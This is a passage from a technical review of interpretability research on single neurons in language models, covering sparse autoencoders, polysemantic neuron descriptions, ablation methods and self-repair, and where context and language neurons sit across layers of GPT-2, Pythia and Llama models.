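x ≈ c + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

where c is a constant vector, d₁, d₂ and so on are learned directions, and almost all of the numbers f are zero for any given token. There can be many more directions than neurons, so "social security" could have a direction of its own that combines neurons A, B and C.

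The AI company Anthropic made this approach popular. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Several of these represent kinds of text, such as legal language, DNA sequences, HTTP requests and Hebrew.

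A single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active in academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

This result is directly relevant to first-layer context neurons because a one-layer model's only layer is its first. It is evidence against a general rule that each context gets its own neuron. But a model with 512 neurons has far fewer to assign to separate contexts than GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 in its first layer alone. Some of these features may also not be contextual. Korean and Hebrew have their own scripts, so a neuron could recognise them from the current token, whereas it would need the surrounding words to recognise legal language.

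Sparse autoencoders also have problems. Their approximation always leaves out part of the original activation, and the missing part may matter. Training can also split one feature into several, for example a French feature into one for French law and another for French cookery. In a related problem called absorption, a specific direction takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A direction for British English might then be inactive in British texts about football because a direction for British football is active instead.

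### Are neurons as sparse as autoencoder directions?

For several years, most researchers who traced a model's computations assumed that individual neurons mixed too many features to be useful. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, which has no privileged basis, instead of the activations of its neurons, and they used an imprecise method to estimate which units matter.

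Their test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. For a chosen set of neurons, the researchers replaced the activations of all the others with average values and computed

faithfulness = (m with only the chosen set − m with no units) / (m for the full model − m with no units)

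where "no units" means that all of them have average values. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with no units and 3.8 with the chosen set, then faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, replacing only the chosen neurons. If the set is complete, the remaining neurons should score close to 0.

To choose the set, they estimated each unit's effect on m using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, kept the units with the largest effects, and tested them on 40 new pairs. With integrated gradients, the usual way to estimate these effects, it still took somewhat fewer autoencoder directions than neurons. With a newer method called RelP, the gap closed. RelP treats each nonlinearity as fixed for a given sentence, so it can estimate every effect in one backward pass through the model instead of ten. RelP produced the set of about 200 neurons that nearly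 accounts for the model's choice of verb. Further tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion.

They then tested the chat version of Llama on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On this question, 257 neurons had large effects, and the researchers picked out 23 with descriptions that made sense, such as one for places in Texas. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions.

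So there is no longer a good reason to assume that studying single neurons will miss what a model is doing. But the neurons in a sparse set may each have more than one meaning. All the agreement sentences follow four templates, so a neuron could have many other uses that those sentences don't reveal. For example, 70M.L1.N111 might well belong to a small set that accounts for how Pythia 70M continues "prime factors", but it would still respond to "International Coven".

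The comparison is also limited in scope. The autoencoders came from an existing collection trained on the outputs of the MLP blocks, the outputs of the attention heads and the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues had combined neuron activations directly, but Arora and colleagues didn't test that approach, and none of their tasks involved dialect or style.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

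If many neurons have several meanings, an automatic description should be able to list them. PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and uses a language model to describe each cluster.

To test a description, they had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance:

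| Neurons in | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Earlier method with one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

PRISM's best description is much better than the single description, but partly because it is the best of five. Its average description is no better than the single one, and for Llama it is barely better than chance. PRISM probably finds meanings that a single description misses, but it also produces descriptions that don't fit.

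PRISM also produces five descriptions for every neuron, even when one would be enough, so it measures how similar the five are and treats a neuron with dissimilar descriptions as polysemantic. This would be a poor test of a dialect neuron. The clusters for neuron 704 might be about football, the health service, Australian cities and prices in pounds, which look unrelated even though British or Commonwealth English explains them all.

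*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings per neuron vary. A language model drafts a broad explanation from the neuron's top examples, splits it into separate conditions and groups similar ones. It then rewrites the explanation for each group several times, checking each version against the neuron's real activations. The paper reports about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The number hardly varied with depth.

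Rewriting improved the explanations in every layer tested. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, the correlation between predicted and real activations rose from 0.45 to 0.51, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The number of meanings also depends on how finely the method groups the conditions, so it is hard to compare with other counts, such as the 2.5 patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

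A different idea is that the strength of a neuron's activation shows which meaning applies. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations for texts labelled by subject or sentiment and found that the values for each label form a roughly bell-shaped curve. They assign each label the range

from μ − τσ to μ + τσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that label, and τ sets the width. One unit in Llama 3.2 3B had middling values on news about computer chips, higher ones on technology stories with a business angle, and lower ones on those that touched on sport or world affairs.

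Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they studied coordinates of the hidden state, not MLP neurons. The ranges were also least useful in early layers. In GPT-2, the curves for different labels overlapped heavily before beginning to separate around layers 5 and 6.

Ranges would be especially unreliable for neuron 704, because the same intermediate value could come from an American article about London or a British article about Texas.

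### Reading the weights without running the model

All of these descriptions depend on a choice of texts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from the neuron's weights instead. Its method, ROTATE, compares a weight vector with the vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives one score per token. If the neuron has a single clear meaning, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near zero. Kurtosis, which is high for distributions with heavy tails, measures how closely the scores fit this pattern.

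A neuron with several meanings has lower kurtosis because its weight vector is a mixture. ROTATE therefore looks for a nearby vector v with higher kurtosis than the original vector w, by minimising

−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + (1 − cosine similarity of v and w)

The second term keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance. After finding one such vector, or "channel", ROTATE hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times in all.

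To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues described it in words, had a language model write texts that did and didn't match the description, and checked whether the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. In two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% and 58% of ROTATE's channels passed, compared with 49% and 46% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders. In Gemma 2 2B, ROTATE scored 46% in layer 4 and 47% in layer 18, against 34% and 37%. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that ROTATE's lead is smaller in layer 4 because early neurons are harder to disentangle, but the lead was no larger in layer 18 of the same model.

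The search for channels uses no text, but the language model that wrote their descriptions was given each channel's top activating examples along with its top tokens, so the descriptions depend partly on the dataset.

ROTATE is also limited for first-layer context neurons because it compares the neuron's input weights directly with token vectors, which shows only how the neuron responds to the current token. Attention heads transform information about earlier tokens before it reaches the neuron, so "London" as the current token and "London" 20 tokens back can have quite different effects on neuron 704. Gibson's token contributions include this transformation, so they are better suited to these neurons. It might still be worth applying the idea behind ROTATE to those contributions to see whether British spellings and British place names separate into two channels.

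### What "the dialect neuron" would mean

At least three neurons respond to dialect, including neuron 704. Neuron 300 has the same list of top tokens as neuron 704, and neuron 1408 responds to both British spellings and football. Calling neuron 704 "the dialect neuron" wrongly suggests that no other neuron responds to dialect, and it also suggests that neuron 704 responds only to dialect.

A combination of neurons might isolate dialect better than any single neuron. Neuron 1939 responds to British news and culture, but its top tokens include no distinctively British spellings. Subtracting some of its activation from that of neuron 704 would partly cancel the effects of "London" and "NHS" while keeping the effect of "colour". A sparse autoencoder could learn a direction like this if it helped to approximate the activations, but this isn't guaranteed.

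It is much harder to show that neuron 704 responds only to dialect. Gurnee and colleagues say that even their clearest context neurons only appear to be monosemantic. Their French neuron also activates on French names in English text, which is a minor exception, but they couldn't rule out that it also responds to a rare, unrelated feature.

We can at least put a limit on how common the exceptions are. If we draw 300 of a neuron's activations at random and all of them are in British or Commonwealth text, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its activations are in other text. The neuron's 300 strongest activations would not support this conclusion, because they aren't a random sample. To find rarer exceptions, Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the strongest activations in texts where the context should be absent. For neuron 704, we would search American court records, recipes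 and computer code for anything that activates it.

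## What does removing a context neuron show?

When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron in Pythia 70M to zero, the model became about 8% worse at predicting French text, while its predictions on other text hardly changed. Probing and activation analysis can show when such a neuron is active, but not whether the model uses its output. Ablation tests this directly by running the model on the same text twice, once normally and once with the neuron's activation replaced by a different value. Nothing else differs, so the replacement must have caused any change in the predictions.

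### What should replace the activation?

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero at every token, while mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of texts. Zero ablation is a natural choice for a neuron whose activation is close to zero whenever its feature is absent, because it removes the signal and changes little else.

But a neuron's resting value, its activation when the feature is absent, may not be zero. Suppose a dialect neuron averages 2.5 in British text and 0.5 in American text, and our collection contains equal amounts of each. These numbers are invented:

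| Replacement value | Change in British text | Change in American text |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Overall mean (1.5) | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| American mean (0.5) | −2.0 | 0 |

During training, the later layers adapted to a neuron that always adds about 0.5 or more. Zero ablation removes this constant as well as the dialect information, so it could raise the loss on American text even if the neuron isn't useful there. Mean ablation keeps a constant, but on American text it adds a weak, false signal of British English. Setting the neuron to its mean on American text gives the cleanest test here, because the model then receives the same signal from the neuron as it would in American text. The mean on British text would be a poor choice because it would leave the dialect signal in place.

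Another option is resample ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on an unrelated text. The choice of method can determine the conclusion. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely different results for the same neurons.

Zero ablation can also affect the final layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream according to its length. Removing an output usually shortens the stream, so the normalisation magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one attention head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The stream became shorter on every token with zero ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on 91% with resampling. They suggest avoiding zero ablation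 or holding the normalisation scale fixed. A neuron usually adds much less to the stream than a head does, so this matters less for a single neuron than for a large group.

### Measuring the damage

The usual measure is the loss on the next token, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. We average the loss over a text, with and without the neuron, and compare texts inside the neuron's context with texts outside it. Here is an invented example with three tokens of each:

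| Text | p before | p after | Loss before | Loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.50, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.45, 0.08, 0.016 | 2.303 | 2.486 | 8.0% |
| English | 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.099, 0.05 | 2.072 | 2.075 | 0.2% |

An 8% rise in loss is large for one neuron. In this example, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct French token falls from 10% to 8.3%.

The apparent effect of removing a neuron can depend on how it is measured. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that removing some neurons from a larger model increased the average lead of the correct answer's score but made the model less accurate. This is probably because the removal helped greatly on some prompts and not at all on others. An average loss can also hide such differences between prompts.

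### The Pythia results

Gurnee and colleagues zero-ablated the French neuron in Pythia 70M at every token, which raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and barely affected other contexts.

The rise in loss on French text shows that the model's predictions depend on the neuron's output. The stable loss on other languages adds little to what the activations already showed. If the neuron is already close to zero in English text, setting it to zero changes almost nothing there, whatever the neuron is for.

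In Pythia 6.9B, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. This may not have been a French neuron, because the paper describes it only as "one neuron" and the example it shows from the 6.9B model is a neuron for US patents. If the figure refers to that neuron, comparing it with the smaller model's French neuron changes both the context and the model size. Removing information about the language could make almost every word harder to predict, whereas removing information about patents might have less effect because patents share most of their vocabulary with other technical English.

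### Why would one neuron matter less in a larger model?

Removing one neuron had an effect about 40 times smaller in Pythia 6.9B than in the smaller model, and Pythia 6.9B has about 43 times as many neurons. This is consistent with each neuron's influence shrinking in proportion to the number of neurons, but two measurements can't establish that rule, and the architecture doesn't require it.

Another possible explanation is that a larger model has several neurons that carry the same information, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model may also have split the feature into narrower ones. We could tell these apart with further ablations. If the neurons are redundant, removing all of them together should increase the loss by much more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. If the model has split the feature, removing one neuron should increase the loss considerably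 on the kind of French text that neuron responds to and little elsewhere.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found a similar drop for the same feature in two models. The researchers trained a question-answering classifier on top of each frozen model, then set to zero the neurons associated with the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that performs the action. Performance fell by 9.4% for GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8% for GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 Medium has less than three times as many neurons, so their number alone probably can't explain an effect nearly twelve times smaller. Redundancy could explain it, but the experiment doesn't test for that.

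### Detecting a style and producing it

A neuron could recognise literary prose without helping the model write it. *Atomic Literary Styling* reports an apparent example in GPT-2 Medium. It compared the model's activations on Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" with those on GPT-4's imitations, and ranked neurons in layers 16 to 23 by how well they separated the two. About 83% of the neurons differed significantly between the texts, so a significant difference is weak evidence of what a neuron does.

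The study then set the ten best-separating neurons to zero, one at a time, and had the model continue three openings from the story by 250 tokens each. The style of these continuations was scored by their short words, sentence length and commas. Four of the ten removals worsened the score, by up to 32.6%, but on average removing a neuron improved it by 8.8%. Removing 50 neurons from layer 21 together raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997.

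The paper suggests that these neurons may hold back literary writing. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation for the results. The model sampled its words partly at random, so the score would vary from run to run even without ablation, and the paper describes no comparison with removing random neurons. The results are also erratic. In layer 21, removing one neuron made the score 13.4% worse, two made almost no difference, five made it 8.0% worse and ten made it 10.8% better.

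Another experiment in the same paper makes this result harder to believe. Strengthening the neurons that responded more strongly to Melville also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas. It would be strange if removing and strengthening such neurons both made the text more literary. The paper also gives the largest difference between the texts as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another, and the neuron whose removal did the most damage is missing from its list of the 20 neurons that best separate the texts.

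So this is weak evidence that style neurons make a model's writing worse. Detecting a property is still different from producing it, because a neuron's input weights and output vector are separate, and the output need not promote the kind of text that the input detects. For example, neurons 300 and 704 in GPT-2 Small respond to the same British words but have opposing output vectors. If one makes British spellings more likely, the other may well make them less likely, although a probe could label both as neurons for British English.

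The effect of removing one neuron is harder to isolate when the model generates text than when it predicts existing text. Gurnee and colleagues measured predictions on existing text, which stays French whatever the model predicts. When a model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early change can alter everything that follows.

### How later components can hide a neuron's role

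A component can be important even if removing it does little damage, because later components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer's output was removed, another layer's output changed to make up for part of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda also found, in several model families including Pythia and GPT-2, that when a single attention head is removed, other changes in the model can make up for part of the loss. They compared the head's direct effect on the correct token's score, which doesn't pass through later layers, with the total change in that score when they removed the head. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other changes have made up the remaining 0.3.

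A model can compensate for a removed component without having a backup that activates only when that component fails. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that work this way, often only a few on a given prompt, and different ones on different prompts. The final layer normalisation also contributes by magnifying the remaining signal. They roughly estimate that it accounts for up to about 30% of the compensation.

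On average the compensation was incomplete, but it varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. A large rise in loss after removing a component is therefore good evidence that the model relies on it, but a small rise is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Rushing and Nanda studied heads and saw compensation mainly in later layers. They did not test early neurons, whose outputs pass through many more layers that could compensate for a removal or make its effect worse.

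Redundancy can hide a neuron's role even if no later component reacts. The other neurons simply keep sending the information they were already sending. Opposing neurons are more awkward. In the invented example of neurons 300 and 704, an input of 3 gave activations of 3 and 2, which partly cancelled to leave a net output of 1:

| Neurons removed | Net output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 704 | 3 |
| 300 | −2 |
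| Both | 0 |

Removing either neuron alone would distort the dialect signal instead of deleting it. Removing one could therefore do more damage than removing both, and neither single ablation would show how much the model relies on information about the dialect.

### What should we compare the result with?

Gurnee and colleagues don't describe a comparison with random neurons. Few of the 12,288 neurons in Pythia 70M can plausibly have an effect as large as 8%, but a comparison would show how unusual the French neuron is.

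*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) includes such a control. It set 2,672 neurons in Pythia 160M that had close counterparts in GPT-2 to zero. It then did the same with five random sets of other neurons, each with as many neurons in every layer as the first set. The model's predictions were much worse without the matched neurons than without the random ones.

Random neurons can still be too weak a control. Many are nearly inactive on any given text, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. A fairer control for the French neuron would be a neuron from the same layer that is about as active on French text and has an output vector of similar length, but is just as active on other languages. Removing either neuron would disturb the residual stream by about the same amount, so if removing the French neuron did more damage, the size of the disturbance couldn't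 explain the difference.

We also need to know how small an effect we can measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compared single-neuron ablations with a sham change about the size of a rounding error, in a model with 250,880 neurons. The median ablation changed the loss by 0.000024, while the sham changed it by about 0.0001. Importance rankings of the neurons from two halves of the data were almost unrelated. The effects in Pythia are well above the sham's effect, since even a 0.2% change in a loss of 2 is 0.004, but the right threshold for Pythia would have to be measured in Pythia itself.

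We should remove groups of neurons as well as single ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) intervened on neurons in a larger model and found strong effects for the first layer as a whole. The 20% of first-layer neurons whose activations best matched the target pattern accounted for 80% of the effect. But changing a single neuron did not alter the model's behaviour on any of the tasks. Shilov and colleagues found one group of six neurons in which any single member was dispensable, but another group in which one neuron was critical.

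Many units can also contribute to a single direction that represents a feature. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a model with specially designed logical units instead of ordinary neurons. One unit distinguished words like "the" and "of" from words with more content. Removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001, but removing the corresponding direction from the first layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same length. The model therefore relied on the feature without depending on that one unit.

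### The context neurons of GPT-2 Small

Researchers have ablated the French neuron in Pythia 70M and, in later work, its German neuron. No one appears to have published an ablation of the first-layer dialect and subject neurons in GPT-2 Small. Gibson tested the input to these neurons by checking whether token contributions predict what the attention heads send to them. Neither that paper nor *positional kernels of attention heads* reports how removing the neurons affects the model's predictions.

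The closest test is in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which studied five separately trained models with the same design as GPT-2 Small. About 5% of neurons were "universal", meaning that they activate on the same inputs in different models. Setting the universal neurons in the first layer to zero raised the loss far more than doing the same in any deeper layer.

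This suggests that some first-layer neurons are very important, but it doesn't suggest that context neurons are. The universal neurons may mostly respond to single tokens or short phrases, and every later layer depends on the first. The control is also puzzling because, according to the paper, removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, made little difference. A model that lost nearly all its neurons should perform terribly, so the researchers may have removed a smaller sample.

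A test of neuron 704 would also need a more focused measure than the one for French, such as the loss on words like "colour" and "favour". Dialect affects only a few of the words in a text, while language affects almost all of them. Suppose one token in 200 is a word with distinct British and American spellings, and removing the neuron raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5. The average loss over all tokens would rise by only 0.0025, which is less than 0.1% of an average loss of 3. The average over a whole British article would therefore almost completely hide the neuron's large effect on spelling.

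## Are contextual features found in early layers or later ones?

The French neuron and the British dialect neuron come from studies that seem to disagree about where context neurons are. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that context neurons in the Pythia models are mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers contain many neurons that detect phrases in combination. Gibson listed 155 context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

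The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Gibson examined only the first layer, so the catalogue shows that context neurons exist there but not whether they are more common there than in other layers. If 5% of first-layer neurons and 15% of middle-layer neurons responded to context, both conclusions would be true of the same model. The evidence for phrase detectors is also compatible with this, because it comes mainly from the weights of whole layers, where a 5% minority could easily go unnoticed.

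We still need to explain why the search in Pythia found contextual features mostly in the middle layers if the first round of attention already provides enough information to recognise a kind of text.

### Counting rounds of attention

Part of the difference is just numbering. Pythia's attention and MLP blocks work in parallel, so its neurons receive information about context one layer later than GPT-2's. We can line the two models up by how many rounds of attention a neuron's input has been through:

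| Rounds of attention | Layer in GPT-2 Small | Layer in Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 (early) | 1 (borderline) |
| 2 | 1 (early) | 2 (middle) |
| 3 | 2 (early) | 3 (past the middle) |

The German neuron in layer 3 of Pythia 70M receives the output of three rounds of attention. In GPT-2 Small, a neuron that receives the output of three rounds would be in layer 2, which counts as early.

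Parallel attention delays context by one layer, whatever the model's size. Pythia 1B has 16 layers, so layers 1, 2 and 3 are early and could all detect context, but its Go neuron is in layer 6. In Pythia 6.9B, parallel attention rules out only one of the eight early layers. How the layers are numbered therefore matters a lot for the smallest model and very little for the largest.

### The best neuron or any neuron?

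Gurnee and colleagues trained probes in every layer, but they usually summarised the results by the layer with the highest score. Suppose the best Java neuron in layer 0 has an F1 of 0.90 and the best in layer 5 has 0.97. A summary like this would report the layer 5 neuron, while Gibson's method would list the layer 0 neuron and miss the one in layer 5. Both studies cover Java, so researchers could check whether this happens by probing every layer of GPT-2 Small for Java neurons.

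Averaging activations over whole passages probably doesn't explain why context neurons are found more often in middle layers. If anything, it should bias the results toward early layers, because it makes token neurons look like context neurons.

The two methods also have different standards for a context neuron. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that are active almost only in one context, and they checked this token by token. Gibson measured how strongly earlier tokens push a neuron up or down when the current token is "the". A neuron could pass the second test and fail the first. For example, suppose a neuron has a bias of −4, astronomy text adds 2 to its pre-activation, and the current token "telescope" adds 5:

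| Current token | Astronomy text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| the | −2 | −4 |
| telescope | 3 | 1 |

This neuron is active on "telescope" in any text and inactive on "the" even in an astronomy article. Its input depends on context, but its activation depends mainly on the current token. Some of the 155 neurons may be like this, because the catalogue is based on the input from the averaging heads, not on recorded activations.

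### Crude signals first, refined ones later?

The labels in the two studies complicate the plausible explanation that early layers count words and later layers turn the counts into something more refined. Gurnee and colleagues probed for languages and sources of text, not dialects. Separating French from German by counting words is much easier than separating British from American English. If the first layer of GPT-2 Small can do the harder task, we'd expect a single round of attention to be enough for the easier one in Pythia.

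Later layers could still improve on the first layer's signal. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one function of MLP layers is saturation, turning gradually accumulating evidence into a steady yes or no. Suppose a signal s is between 0.5 and 0.9 in French text, depending on how many distinctively French words are nearby, and between 0 and 0.2 in English text. Two later neurons with different thresholds and opposing output vectors, like the invented pair based on neurons 300 and 704, could turn s into the same signal for every French text and no signal for English text.

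Saturation alone would not raise a probe's score on single tokens, because a threshold on s already separates the two languages perfectly. To score higher than a first-layer neuron, a later neuron has to combine several noisy first-layer neurons or use evidence that the first layer lacks, such as phrases like "at the weekend", which would help identify dialect.

The activation ranges that Haider and colleagues measured in GPT-2 also suggest that kinds of text become easier to separate in later layers. But those ranges were for coordinates of the hidden state, so they don't measure how selective the neurons in each layer are.

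Early layers may also be needed for other computations. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a main function of these layers is detokenization, or joining tokens into more useful units. They add that computing a feature before later layers need it could cause interference in the meantime. This could explain why Pythia has few early context neurons, although it doesn't explain why GPT-2 Small has so many.

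The search method and the parallel design could together explain much of the disagreement. Neither study shows whether GPT-2 Small's middle layers contain more context neurons than its first layer, or more selective ones.

### How the entropy score selects neurons

Studies of larger models have compared layers directly, mostly using a score that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced to find neurons for particular languages. They call it language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. Dividing by the total over all n languages gives

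qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

and the score is the entropy of these shares:

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

Entropy is low when one share is much larger than the others, and highest when they are all equal. With two languages, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. Here are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | Active on French tokens | Active on English tokens | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
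| A | 60% | 5% | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.27 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.69 |
| C | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.27 |
| D | 30% | 1% | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.14 |

Neurons A and C have the same score, although C is hardly ever active. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron to be active often enough in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. From the remaining neurons, they take those with the lowest entropy, about 1% of all neurons in the model.

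With a threshold of 0.515, this procedure would select neuron A but reject D, even though D is the most selective of the four. It would also miss any context neuron that is active on fewer than half of the tokens in its own context. If such neurons are more common in early layers, those layers would appear to have fewer context neurons than they do. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which used the score for programming languages, warns that the score depends heavily on the choice of thresholds.

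The 1% cut-off also makes each layer's count depend on the scores in other layers. In GPT-2 Small, 1% of all neurons is about 369. If the 155 first-layer neurons all qualified, they would make up 42% of that group, but if later neurons were slightly more selective, none of the 155 might qualify. A layer profile based on this score shows where the most selective neurons are, but a layer with none of them may still contain useful context neurons.

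*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as "language-specific" if its entropy is low enough. Counting every neuron that is active in a language is a much less selective alternative. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used this method as a baseline, and it produced large sets of neurons that overlapped between languages.

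More seriously, the score, like a probe on passage averages, can't separate the effect of context from that of the current token, so even a layer-0 neuron in Pythia could count as a French neuron. This confusion is especially likely for languages with their own scripts. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses the score, concludes that script matters more than structure. Tang and colleagues likewise found that about a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, probably because the two languages share characters.

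### Layer profiles in larger models

Tang and colleagues found language neurons at both ends of LLaMA-2 70B. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, used the same score on 21 languages in newer models and found them mainly in later layers. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, replaced languages with cultures, and Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, replaced them with varieties of Arabic. All four used a version of the entropy score:

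| Study | Model | Layers | Selected for | Where the neurons are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | LLaMA-2 70B | 80 | Language | About 7,000 in the second layer, about 100 per layer in layers 5–47, over 1,000 in each of the last four |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Language | Mostly layers 17–28, with small peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9 |
| Namazifard and Galke | Llama 2 7B | 32 | Language and culture | Upper layers, with a second peak at the bottom |
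| Namazifard and Galke | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Language and culture | Upper layers |
| Elozeiri and colleagues | ALLaM 7B | 32 | Arabic variety | 69.5% in layers 29–31 |
| Elozeiri and colleagues | Fanar 9B | 42 | Arabic variety | 50.6% in layers 37–41 |

(The Arabic percentages count a neuron once for each variety it responds to.)

The language neurons selected by this score aren't always concentrated in late layers. In LLaMA-2 70B, about 30% of them were in a single early layer. Gurgurov and colleagues note that their result contrasts with such earlier findings, but they also used different texts and more languages, so comparing the two studies doesn't show what caused the difference.

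Namazifard and Galke provide a better comparison because they used the same data and method on both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two models have the same number of layers and are similar in size, but only Llama 2 has the early peak, so the difference between profiles must come at least partly from the models. Namazifard and Galke suggest that multilingual models organise language more hierarchically, whereas Llama 2 is mainly an English model. This explanation is doubtful because Gurgurov and colleagues include BLOOM, which is deliberately multilingual, among the earlier models that did not show the late-only pattern.

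Parallel attention can't explain why contextual features tend to be found in Llama 3.1's later layers either, because the Llama models don't use it. As in GPT-2, the MLP block reads the output of the same layer's attention heads, so even the first layer's neurons can receive information about context.

The distribution of language neurons in LLaMA-2 70B doesn't clearly fit either of the small-model studies. The model has the fewest language neurons around its middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues' results would lead us to expect them. But many of the neurons in its second layer may respond to tokens or scripts rather than context, so the distribution doesn't clearly support Gibson's result either.

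### Recognising a language or producing it

Neurons in late layers may be active in French text because they help to choose the next French word, rather than because they recognise French. Gurnee and colleagues call the conversion of a model's internal concepts back into tokens retokenization, and expect it mainly in late layers. The two functions are hard to tell apart in ordinary text because the word after a French word is nearly always French. A neuron that promotes French words will therefore be active throughout a French text and have a low entropy. Any method that selects neurons by how often they are active in running text will pick up these neurons too.

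Tang and colleagues similarly propose that the bottom layers convert text from different languages into a shared representation, and the top layers convert the result back into words of the right language. When they set the neurons for Simplified Chinese in LLaMA-2 70B to zero and asked it in Chinese to describe standing on top of Everest, it still described the climb, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. In this example, zeroing the neurons seems to have affected the language of the answer but not the model's comprehension of the question. Across a larger set of questions, the score for its Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale. Removing random neurons instead lowered it only to 4.18. But the experiment removed the early and late neurons together, so it doesn't show which caused the damage.

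Gurgurov and colleagues used the logit lens to find in which layers the output language appears. This method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, words in the target language mostly appeared in layers 25 to 30, close to the peak in language neurons at layers 27 and 28. They then asked the model simple questions in one language while setting that language's neurons to zero and increasing the activations of another language's neurons. With the largest set of neurons they tried, the model answered in the second language 55.4% of the time.

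These results show that the selected neurons influence which language the model writes, but not that the model first recognises the language in the late layers. We could distinguish recognising a language from writing in it by giving the model a French passage and asking for an answer in German. The activity of a neuron that tracks the passage's language should still indicate French, while that of a neuron that helps produce the answer should indicate German.

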